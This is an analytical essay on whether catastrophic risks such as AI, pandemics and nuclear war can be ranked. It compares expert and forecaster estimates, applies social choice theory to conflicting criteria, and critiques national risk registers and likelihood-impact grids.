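No calculation of this kind exists for most of the dangers that worry people today. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave his personal estimates of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put artificial intelligence that does not share human values at one in 10, engineered pandemics at one in 30, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at one in 1,000 each. His figure for natural pandemics was one in 10,000. He wrote that the estimates were meant to show the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

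A factor of three seems a narrow margin of uncertainty for dangers like these. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) compares Ord's figure for engineered pandemics with the judgement of Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Piers Millett, who considered extinction from this cause possible but "extremely low" in probability. The estimates may differ partly because Ord also counts a permanent collapse that people survive.

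Two years after Ord's book, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, which its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part, some of them superforecasters and others experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts and in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments, which gave participants a reason to explain their reasoning and listen to others.

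The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The institute's original report on the tournament gave these median forecasts for the period to 2100, which stand here beside Ord's estimates:

| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Experts, extinction | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Experts, catastrophe |
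|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The experts thought extinction was six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction from engineered pandemics a hundred times as likely. Months of argument did little to narrow these gaps. The experts' higher figures for artificial intelligence hardly moved the superforecasters. The organisers said they could not explain why people with good reasons to persuade each other had failed to converge.

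Discussion had much more effect on the risk managers at the fictional Centerville school, but they could all accept the estimates on their summary sheets. Participants in the tournament disagreed about the estimates themselves, as members of the homeland security panels had when they considered nuclear terrorism.

### Whether order is steadier than size

The estimates differ less in how they order some of the dangers than in the sizes they give them. The superforecasters and the experts both rank artificial intelligence as the most likely cause of extinction. It also tops Ord's list, though his figure is 26 times the superforecasters'. Ord considers it 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as nuclear war, while the ratio is about five in both groups' forecasts. Ord and the two groups disagree about the order of the other dangers. Ord considers engineered pandemics far more dangerous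 than nuclear war, the experts consider them less than twice as dangerous, and the superforecasters consider nuclear war seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics.

A ranking can be more reliable than the estimates behind it because, as with the costs of coal and oil, an error that affects both sides equally does not change their order. A forecaster's general gloom therefore does not change her ranking. Uneven errors are likely when people know much more about one danger than about the other. They are also likely in the expert columns, because specialists on each danger supplied the forecast for it, so the 3 per cent for artificial intelligence and the 0.55 per cent for nuclear war came from different people.

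The severity threshold can also change the order, as Baum's argument would suggest. The superforecasters ranked artificial intelligence first among extinction risks, but ranked nuclear war first among risks of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

Natural dangers offer a more secure comparison. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. The logic is easy to check. If the genus has existed for about two million years, a yearly risk of that size would have given it only a 10 per cent chance of lasting this long:

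(1 − 1/870,000)²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

If the natural risk of extinction were much higher than about one in 8,700 per century, humanity would have needed extraordinary luck to survive this long. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent for artificial intelligence is more than 30 times that limit, so it could be too high by a large factor and artificial intelligence would still rank above natural risks. Baum has cautioned that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not. Someone who thinks the danger from artificial intelligence is close to zero can also accept the whole calculation and still reject the ranking, because only the estimate of natural risk is based on a historical record.

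People who study existential risk read many of the same books and talk to one another, so their agreement about which risk ranks first is also weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement among the American risk panels was weaker for the same reason. In the British polls, where members of the public named likely causes of extinction, artificial intelligence came last of the five main causes.

### Who has been right so far

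The tournament also included questions that would be answered early, which gave the institute some chance to see who was forecasting well. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of them, and the superforecasters and the experts had done about equally well overall.

Both groups had underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models actually reached on three standard tests:

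| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts had given each result two to three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the three tests were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 17 to 1 in the experts' favour. But better language models do better on all three, so the weight of the evidence is closer to that of a single test.

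It is also evidence about how fast the technology improves, not directly about whether the technology will kill everyone. Someone can come to expect faster progress and still believe that people will stay in control. Short-term questions help to settle a dispute about extinction only when the two sides expect different answers, and on many of those in the tournament they did not. Waiting will not settle the dispute either. If humanity is still here in 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99 per cent chance and the experts 94 per cent. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.05, which is hardly a reason to prefer them to the experts.

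The forecasts in the table date from 2022, and Ord's from 2020. Neither reflects the progress in artificial intelligence since then, so they are better evidence of how much informed people can disagree than of the current risk.

### What RAND would not rank

A 2022 US law required an official assessment of global catastrophic risks. In RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) estimate the likelihood and consequences of six such risks "where feasible". They chose not to rank the six by probability or expected harm, but compared them by how widely the effects would spread, how good the evidence is, and whether the risk is likely to change over the next decade.

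| Danger | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; limited on timing and global effects | Steady or lower |
| Asteroids and comets | One 3-kilometre object in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation | Steady or lower |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so | Higher |
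| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades | Higher |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong that natural ones will increase; little on accidents or engineered diseases | Higher |
| Artificial intelligence | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently higher, but unclear by how much |

The team gave two reasons for declining to go further. There is so little evidence about several of the dangers that its members would have had low confidence in any probability, even one from a structured survey of experts. The dangers also arise in such different ways that a single scale would hide more than it revealed. The team instead described how each disaster might unfold, which can show where someone could intervene even if nobody knows how likely the disaster is. It judged the harm in four categories: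 deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to societies and the loss of human capabilities.

This puts RAND at odds with Beard and colleagues, who argue that governments and researchers need numbers to set priorities or weigh one risk against another. Both have a point. Estimates for nuclear war run from negligible to over 80 per cent, which is too wide a range to justify a precise rank. But a department with one budget for six dangers will still have to divide the money, and descriptions of the dangers are not enough to decide how.

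RAND's figures would support a fuller ranking than RAND offered. By those figures, supereruptions are more than 600 times as frequent as impacts by 3-kilometre asteroids. This order holds even though estimates of eruption frequency vary widely. For an eruption on the scale of Toba, in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports estimates from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million, and even the longest of these intervals is shorter than the one for the asteroid. The ranking by danger to humanity is less certain, because volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause extinction.

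Willis and colleagues reasonably recommend detailed plans for dangers with adequate evidence and more research on the others. They warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability. But hurried officials could still mistake a list of well-understood dangers for a list of important ones, much as the EPA once kept funding work on the problems it already had data about.

### Dangers on nobody's list

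The law named six dangers for RAND to study. Severe solar storms are not among them, but the team uses these storms to illustrate how a government might manage a risk. The team also warns that other threats could emerge at any time.

In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research on making "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that such bacteria might escape both predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Neither Ord's table nor the RAND assessment has a separate entry for them. They could fall under engineered pandemics, but people who estimated that risk before 2024 were probably thinking about diseases that pass from person to person, not an organism that might also spread through soil and crops.

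Ord tried to allow for such cases by including an entry for unforeseen dangers that humans might create, which he put at one in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. Including the entry is honest, but no one can check the number. The history of science shows how often researchers discover new dangers, but it does not show how often an undiscovered one turns out to be fatal. The only way to plan for such dangers is to make societies better able to withstand disasters in general.

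A list of individual dangers also leaves out their combinations. Beard and colleagues observe that global catastrophes tend to involve several failures at once, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a disease would be more likely to cause extinction together with other factors than by itself. Suppose a war and an engineered pandemic each have a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given decade, and humanity would survive either but not both. If they were independent, the chance of both would be one in 10,000. If war raised the chance of the pandemic to 10 per cent, because laboratories lost control of their stocks or governments used them as weapons, the chance of both would be one in 1,000. An analyst who considered only whether each danger could end humanity on its own would answer no for both, and so would leave this one-in-1,000 chance of extinction off the list.

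## Whether a ranking can survive disagreement about criteria

Even if researchers knew the exact size of every danger that RAND studied, officials would still have to weigh deaths, losses to future people and unfairness against each other to rank the dangers. People disagree about how to do that, and the objection's second premise is that no ranking is credible until they agree.

One way to test the premise is to treat the criteria as voters. Each criterion produces a ranking of the dangers, much as a voter ranks candidates, and officials need a rule to combine these rankings into one. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, includes several results about such rules.

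### A cycle of three dangers

Imagine a ministry that is comparing an infectious disease (A), a long-lived pollutant that spreads round the world (B) and toxic waste dumps in poor districts (C). It has reliable evidence on three criteria:

| Criterion | Worst | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present deaths | A | B | C |
| Loss to future people | B | C | A |
| Unfairness | C | A | B |

A natural rule is to call one danger worse than another if it is worse on most of the criteria. Suppose dangers A, B and C are compared on deaths, unfairness and future loss. A is worse than B on deaths and unfairness, B is worse than C on deaths and future loss, and C is worse than A on future loss and unfairness. The ranking is then circular, and no danger comes first.

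The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among voters in 1785. It lets whoever sets the order of comparisons determine the result. If the ministry compares A with B and then compares the worse of the two with C, C ranks as the worst danger. If it starts with B and C, A ranks worst, and if it starts with A and C, B does.

Cycles are fairly rare in small cases. Three criteria can order three dangers in 216 ways, leaving out ties, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. The ministry could use majority rule, but it would have no ranking if a cycle occurred.

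### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a good rule might have to meet. Applied to dangers and criteria, they are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever orders the criteria give.
- **Social ordering:** it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
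- **Weak Pareto:** a danger that is worse than another on every criterion ranks above it.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no criterion decides every comparison in which it separates the two dangers.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two dangers depends only on how the criteria order those two.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives. Anyone who wants a complete ranking from orderings alone therefore has to give up one of the other conditions.

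A ministry could give up non-dictatorship by ranking dangers by future loss and using the other criteria only to break ties. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) considers a similar rule for choosing between scientific theories that always puts fit with the data first. He objects that data contain random errors, so a slightly better fit may mean nothing. The objection is stronger for catastrophes, because a small and doubtful difference in future loss would outweigh any number of deaths today.

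If we give up independence, we can use the Borda count, which awards points for each place. With four dangers, the worst on each criterion gets four points, the second worst gets three, and so on down to one. Suppose there are three criteria. A is worst and B second on the first, while B is worst and A second on the other two, so A has 10 points and B has 11. Researchers then find that the other two dangers rank between A and B on the first criterion. B loses two points and falls behind A, although every criterion still orders A and B as before. Panels that average ranks are using this rule, so their results can depend on what else is on the list.

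Some philosophers think the first condition is too strong when criteria take the place of voters. Susan Hurley argued that a person can change how they rank the options, but a moral criterion's ranking is fixed. *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (Okasha 2015) discusses a related point by Michael Morreau, that if one theory is simpler than another, this could not have been otherwise. But a theory's fit with the data could have been different, and so could the number of people a danger kills. Organisers who choose a method before they have the estimates need one that can handle many possible results.

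Restricting the domain is more promising when the voters are people. Suppose the members of a panel disagree only about how far ahead to look. Each has a favourite point on a line from immediate to distant dangers, and likes options less the further they are from that point. With an odd number of members, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle member's favourite wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and colleagues found evidence from deliberative polls that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences towards this pattern. Deliberation can therefore make a vote more coherent even if nobody changes sides, provided that people come to agree on which question divides them.

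### Scores that can be compared

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen found another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they make no distinction between A killing ten more people than B and A killing ten million more. Sen let the rules use numbers, but found that this worked only if one person's numbers could be compared with another's or, for dangers, if scores on one criterion could be compared with scores on another.

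For example, an analyst scores dangers X and Y out of ten for deaths and for unfairness, then adds each danger's two scores. In the last column, she scores unfairness out of 20 instead.

| Danger | Deaths | Unfairness | Total | Total with unfairness out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Changing the scale reverses the ranking, although the dangers are the same. The totals are meaningful only if people have weighted the criteria by deciding how much unfairness is as bad as a given number of deaths.

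Multiplying the scores stops a change of units from altering the ranking, but analysts can still disagree about weights. X gets 14 and Y gets 15, and doubling the unfairness scores gives 28 and 30, so Y stays ahead. Okasha points out that this comparison needs only a separate scale with a true zero for each criterion. People can then compare percentage changes across criteria, which is enough to escape Arrow's result if no score is negative. But an analyst who thinks deaths matter more can square the death scores before multiplying, which puts X ahead by 98 to 45, so the power acts as a weight. Multiplication would also give a danger with no unfairness a total of zero, however many people it killed.

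Expected harm is also a product of two quantities, probability and harm. Okasha gives a similar example from science. Bayesians rank hypotheses by multiplying how plausible each was beforehand by how well it predicts the evidence, and they have independent arguments for multiplying the two. Probability theory provides no such argument for a particular way of combining deaths and unfairness.

Stegenga (2015), replying to Okasha in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that the escape is often available. He argues that most of the criteria scientists use, such as fruitfulness, only rank theories and have no common scale, and that philosophers disagree about which criteria should count. Okasha answers that the criteria need not share a scale, but accepts that his solution works only in some cases. The criteria for ranking dangers are mixed. Deaths have a natural unit and a true zero, whereas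 an unfairness score of six may mean only that a danger is more unfair than one scored five.

Another proposal is to grade each danger on each criterion. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* applies this idea to scientific theories, and many risk panels already rate dangers high, medium or low. Dangers can then be ranked by their middle grade, which is high for a danger graded high on two criteria and low on a third. This method meets versions of all Arrow's conditions, because a grade carries more information than a place in an order. But "high" must mean the same on every criterion, so somebody has to decide how much unfairness is as serious as "high" mortality.

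Practical methods have the same limitation. *Critical review of methods for risk ranking of food related hazards* (van der Fels-Klerx, van Asselt and colleagues, 2016) sorts the methods it covers into eleven groups. Only four of these can handle microbes, chemicals and poor nutrition alike: multi-criteria analysis, risk matrices, surveys of people's preferences and expert judgement. These four are also the ones that depend most openly on judgement. For example, users of multi-criteria analysis must choose the weights, and somebody must decide where "medium" ends and "high" begins in a risk matrix.

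Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued that two scientists could agree on what makes a theory good, weight those qualities differently and rationally choose different theories. Okasha concludes that making scores comparable brings back Kuhn's problem. Under Arrow's theorem no rule is acceptable, but with richer information many are, and there is no agreed way to choose among them. Sen described a similar "embarrassment of riches" in measures of poverty in his Nobel lecture. Stirling's appeal to Arrow therefore supports his claim that no single ranking is definitive, but it doesn't show that every comparison is unsettled.

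### What can be ranked without agreed weights

Many acceptable rules may still agree about a particular pair. Suppose a panel has scored three new dangers out of ten and decided that the scores can be added once they have weights:

| Danger | Present deaths | Future loss | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Danger P is worse than danger Q on every criterion, so it ranks above Q whatever positive weights the criteria are given. People who disagree about the weights can still accept that ranking.

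R is harder to place because it does little harm now but threatens a great deal later. Let w be the weight on future loss, and divide the remaining weight equally between the other two criteria. The totals are:

P: 7.5(1 − w) + 6w = 7.5 − 1.5w

Q: 5.5(1 − w) + 4w = 5.5 − 1.5w

R: 2.5(1 − w) + 9w = 2.5 + 6.5w

R passes Q when 8w is more than 3, and passes P when 8w is more than 5. This gives three possible rankings:

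| Weight on future loss | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | P, Q, R |
| Between 0.375 and 0.625 | P, R, Q |
| Above 0.625 | R, P, Q |

Someone who gives future loss a tenth of the weight and someone who gives it a third agree on the whole ranking. Dividing the remaining weight unequally has little effect on the thresholds. The one between Q and R stays at 0.375, and the one between P and R stays between about 0.57 and 0.67.

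A partial ranking puts one danger above another only if every reasonable set of weights does so. If all positive weights are reasonable, the panel can say that P is worse than Q but cannot rank R against either. If everyone agrees that future loss deserves between 0.4 and 0.55 of the weight, the panel can rank all three from worst to least bad as P, R, Q, without agreeing on an exact figure.

Even the shortest of these partial rankings is useful. Sen argues in *Reason and Justice* that reasoning can be complete without finding the best option. People may have to settle for a "maximal" one, meaning that no other option is better. Among the dangers, P and R are maximal because no other danger on the list is clearly worse than either. An official could defend treating P or R as the worst, but not Q.

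### The limits of a partial ranking

Long lists of criteria make such clear results less common. If the criteria were unrelated, the chance that one of two dangers would be worse on all k of them would be 2 × (½)ᵏ, which is one in four for three criteria but one in 65,536 for the 17 on the homeland security sheets. In practice many criteria are correlated, as deaths and injuries are. The three groups in that trial still agreed on 34 of 45 pairs, which suggests that people's weights vary much less than a rule allowing every positive weight would permit.

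If a danger must be worse on every criterion to rank higher, any single criterion can also block the ranking. Pini, Rossi and colleagues show that Arrow's theorem and related results still hold when rankings may leave some pairs unordered, although they also find cases in which good rules exist. A partial ranking lets people avoid inventing an order when the criteria conflict, but it doesn't give them a rule that is fair to every criterion and decides every case.

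The choice of scale can also affect the ranking, just as a weight does. R's score of nine for future loss is only one and a half times P's. Someone who believes that R threatens thousands of times as many future lives as P does would reject a scale that stops at ten. If R scored 9,000 instead, it would rank above P once w exceeded about 0.0006, so the panel could give future loss very little weight and still put R first. Publishing the weights without explaining the scale would leave readers unaware of the most important choice.

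Dominance also assumes that every criterion has a positive weight. A person who thinks human extinction would be good on balance counts the loss of future people as a benefit. If she gives that benefit enough weight, she will reverse the order of P and Q. Dominance therefore requires people to agree on whether each criterion makes a danger better or worse, though not on how much weight it has.

### When neither danger is worse

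The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls being "on a par". In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither seems more creative than the other. If they were equally creative, a slightly more creative Mozart would be more creative than Michelangelo, but he does not seem to be.

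The same test works for dangers. Suppose a panel cannot say which is worse, a drought that will kill 40,000 people or a rising sea that will force a million islanders to leave their country forever. If the two were equally bad, one more death would make the drought the worse of the two, but most people would probably still be undecided.

The same is true of a partial ranking. If a panel accepts any weight on future loss from 0.5 to 0.7, it cannot order P and R. Raising P's score for deaths from 8 to 8.2 moves the threshold from 0.625 to about 0.63, and raising the score to the maximum of 10 moves the threshold to about 0.67. Both thresholds are within the panel's range, so it still cannot order the two.

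This does not prove that Chang is right, because the panel members may not know which danger is worse, or "worse" may be too vague to settle the case, as John Broome has suggested about examples like hers. If the members don't know, more thought or discussion might help. But if the dangers are on a par, there is no order to find, and demanding one will produce a false answer. In either case, a panel that can't order two dangers may still be certain that both are worse than a third.

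### Agreement without shared reasons

Two people can agree that P is worse than R for different reasons, one caring most about deaths and the other about unfairness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of agreement in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995). He observed that people may want to protect an endangered species because they think they owe it to nature, because they value stable ecosystems or because the species might yield medicines. Similarly, judges often agree on a decision without agreeing on a general theory of law.

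Sunstein's point weakens the demand for agreed criteria, since a panel can agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it. But such a verdict is hard to extend to new dangers. If a new danger causes many deaths and is perfectly fair, the two people who agreed about P and R may disagree about it, and they can't use their earlier agreement to settle it.

A vote on verdicts can also conflict with a vote on reasons. Suppose three officials agree that a danger deserves emergency funding only if it is both likely and severe:

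| Official | Likely? | Severe? | Emergency funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most officials in a group can think a danger is likely, and most can think it is severe, yet most may vote against funding because too few believe both. The result depends on whether they vote on the reasons or on the conclusion. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied this problem in courts in 1986. It can occur even when the vote is unanimous. If funding required three conditions and each of three officials rejected a different one, all three would vote against it, although a majority accepted every condition.

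### Uncertainty about values

The disagreement can also lie within one person. A minister may be unsure how much future people matter, and philosophers have proposed several methods for deciding under such moral uncertainty. Suppose she gives a 45 per cent chance that only future loss counts, 30 per cent that only present deaths count and 25 per cent that only unfairness counts.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended acting on the view one finds most probable. That puts R first, because R has the highest score for future loss. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord instead recommend averaging over the views, if the views measure value in comparable terms:

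P: (0.45 × 6) + (0.30 × 8) + (0.25 × 7) = 6.85

R: (0.45 × 9) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.25 × 3) = 5.4

Now P comes first. The probabilities act as weights, and the problem of scale returns. If a point of future loss is worth ten points on the other views, P gets 31.15 and R gets 41.85, so R leads again. For views that supply only an order, MacAskill and his co-authors recommend a form of the Borda count, which can make the result depend on which other items are on the list. Nick Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain.

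One objection is that people would have to agree on the method. If the minister is unsure which method is right, she can give each one a probability too, but then she needs another method to combine them. The methods also start from one person's uncertainty, whereas a government has to deal with confident people who disagree with each other. Citizens who think future people don't matter have no reason to accept the minister's 45 per cent.

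These methods are still useful for testing a result. P ranks above Q on all three views, so any reasonable way of combining them should also rank P above Q. The minister can rely on that comparison without choosing a method, but not on the order of P and R.

### How much agreement a ranking needs

The objection's second premise is too strong if it means that people must agree on every criterion and its exact weight. They need to agree only closely enough that their weights all fall on the same side of the threshold for a given comparison. To rank P and Q, they need to agree only on which criteria count and in which direction. To rank P and R, they must also accept a common scale and agree whether future loss deserves more or less than about three-fifths of the weight on that scale.

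Deciding which weights are reasonable is a value judgement, and a panel could exclude anyone whose weights would change its preferred order. Publishing the threshold reduces this problem. People with opposite values can all accept that R ranks above P if future loss gets more than 0.625 of the weight and the rest is split equally. Each reader can then work out which order follows from their own weights. This conditional ranking requires agreement on the scores and the scale, but not on the weights.

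A government must eventually divide its budget, however, and it needs more than a list of conditions to do so. Waiting for unanimity would give a veto to whoever benefits from the existing budget. When people's weights fall on both sides of a threshold, the government can hold a vote or let an elected minister decide. People often accept a decision they voted against if they think the procedure was fair. The cycle is a good reason to fix the agenda before a vote.

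## Lists that set immediate harms beside catastrophes

In the summer of 2026, the British government and an international group of researchers each published a list that sets everyday harms beside possible catastrophes. Before scoring any dangers, both had to choose a time horizon, a scale of harm and a way of combining different kinds of damage. Those choices explain much of the order in each list.

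### The British register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, from heavy snow to terrorist attacks.

Officials begin by describing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), this is the worst plausible version of the risk once highly unlikely extremes have been set aside. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. They then give the scenario two scores:

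| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Experts from industry, universities, charities and local bodies review the risks, and the government plots them on a grid. In the 2026 edition, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply share the worst position, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent.

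The impact score covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The score is based on the most severe consequences, so officials don't have to weigh all seven dimensions against each other. They still need a common scale, because a danger can reach the top grade through deaths or through economic loss, and somebody has to decide how many deaths are as serious as a given economic loss.

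For accidents and natural hazards, officials consider the next five years. For attacks they consider only the next two, because malicious threats can change faster. Suppose an accident and an attack each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. If the likelihood bands refer to the whole period, the chances are:

accident: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

attack: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0%

The accident would score 4 and the attack 3, although they are equally likely in any given year. Assessing attacks over the shorter period of two years places them lower on the grid, though that may well be as far ahead as anyone can judge an enemy's plans.

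Slow-moving dangers such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of artificial intelligence are not on the grid. The UK Government calls these "chronic" risks and covers 26 of them separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). It explained in an earlier edition of the register that it left them out to make the register more usable for emergency planners. That is a good reason, since a fire service can't rehearse for a century of warming the way it can for a flood. But the grid doesn't show whether the government thinks climate change is worse than a power cut.

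Chronic risks enter the register indirectly, because officials must show how these risks make sudden events worse. The register therefore counts climate change through its effects on floods and heatwaves, but only effects within five years. The Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding and that the number could reach 8 million by 2050, though most of that increase would come after the register's five-year period.

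### How a grid can misorder dangers

The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that a grid of likelihood and impact can place a smaller danger above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. But an ounce of fuel counts as negligible damage, while ten pounds counts as marginal or even critical, so the first leak comes out as a medium risk and the second as a high one. In a week, however, the first leak spills

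5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds

which is more than five times as much as the second.

The mistake happens because all dangers within a band get the same score, however much they differ. The British likelihood scale could produce the same mistake. Suppose an impact score of 4 meant between 200 and 1,000 deaths. A danger with a 4.9 per cent chance of killing 900 people would rank below one with a 5.1 per cent chance of killing 210, although the expected deaths are 44 for the first and 11 for the second.

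Errors become more common when the worst dangers are also the rarest. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that a random choice can then do better than the grid. To see how, let likelihood and harm each run from 0 to 1, and divide both scales at 0.5. Suppose that the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every danger on the list:

| Danger | Likelihood | Harm | Rating | Expected harm |
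|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low on both, so low | 0.14 |
| K | 0.10 | 0.65 | High on one, so medium | 0.065 |

K gets the higher rating but has less than half the expected harm. Every "medium" danger on this list has less expected harm than every "low" one, because the "medium" dangers all fall below 0.125 and the "low" ones all fall above it. An official who used the grid to compare a "medium" danger with a "low" one would be wrong every time, while tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time on average.

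This example is extreme. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's worry on data about infections from blood transfusions, where the more severe harms are less frequent. They confirmed the problem but found its practical effect was limited, and recommended using such grids to inform decisions but not to determine them.

A grid's ranking of two scenarios is certain to be correct only when one scenario is in a higher band for both likelihood and impact. If dangers were spread evenly and independently over the 25 squares of the British grid, about 32 per cent of pairs would meet this condition. The proportion would be smaller if the severe dangers were mostly rare. Readers who trust the scores can get a sound partial ranking by treating all other pairs as unordered.

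### What national registers leave out

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson published a broader criticism of national risk assessments in 2023. In a summary of their paper, they describe ranking six invented risks by expected deaths, then changing the assumptions. They varied the scenario (challenging or worst case), the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate (0 or 3 per cent) and the decision rule. The choice of assumptions led to different priorities in seven of their eight analyses. They also found that three of the risks sat close together in the top-priority corner of a grid, even though one had 20 times as many expected deaths as another.

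They also complain that these assessments leave out the largest dangers. They examined five national assessments, and the researcher Kevin Kohler examined nine. Few if any global catastrophes appeared in either set. Kohler also found that COVID-19 had already exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most of the assessments he studied.

A worst-case scenario that excludes extremes can leave out most of the expected harm. Suppose a disease has a 10 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 10 million:

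0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

An official who dismisses the second outcome as too unlikely ignores ten-elevenths of the total. The bands have a similar effect at the corner of the grid, because everything below 0.2 per cent gets the lowest likelihood score and nothing can score higher than "catastrophic". A one in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths would occupy the same square as a one in 1,000 chance that everyone in Britain dies, even though the latter has nearly 700 times as many expected deaths.

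Boyd and Wilson argue that several existential risks would outrank the usual entries even if officials counted only deaths among people now alive and looked only one year ahead. This is arithmetically plausible. If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000 a year, as for danger C in the invented example, Britain's 69 million people would face about 690 expected deaths a year, far more than floods usually cause there. But nobody can confirm the one in 100,000, so this argument has the same weakness as Shulman and Thornley's.

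Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to leave a danger out, because officials already list dangers they can barely estimate. Boyd and Wilson mention that the Swiss government put the annual chance of a severe solar storm at one in 80 in 2015 and at one in 1,700 five years later. They also report that the European Commission advises governments to include any risk, however rare, that would probably cost more than 0.6 per cent of national income, and ideally to look at least 25 to 35 years ahead. Britain looks only five years ahead.

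Their criticism applies only in part to the 2026 register. One of its top two entries is a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, and it also lists a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies. That entry shares a square with heatwaves and three kinds of flooding. One likely reason is that scoring focuses mainly on effects inside the country, even for events abroad, as the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* set out for an earlier edition. Under that approach, a nuclear war on another continent could kill many millions of people and still score no higher than a British flood.

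The government also keeps some highly sensitive scenarios out of the public register, so officials may have considered risks that it omits. But Sam Hilton, an affiliate of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argued that the internal assessment had the same gap. Hilton's evidence to Parliament, *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, drew on 12 interviews with civil servants and concluded that the assessment did not sufficiently explore emerging risks, risks of low probability and high impact, or risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

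The best defence of the register is that its readers have to respond to emergencies. Officials accept that they cannot predict events exactly, so they prepare for consequences that many dangers share, with stockpiles and expert response teams. They need a range of realistic scenarios much more than a correct ranking. A local council would have no use for a plan for human extinction. But a finance ministry would be misusing the grid if it relied on it to divide money between flood walls and preventing nuclear war.

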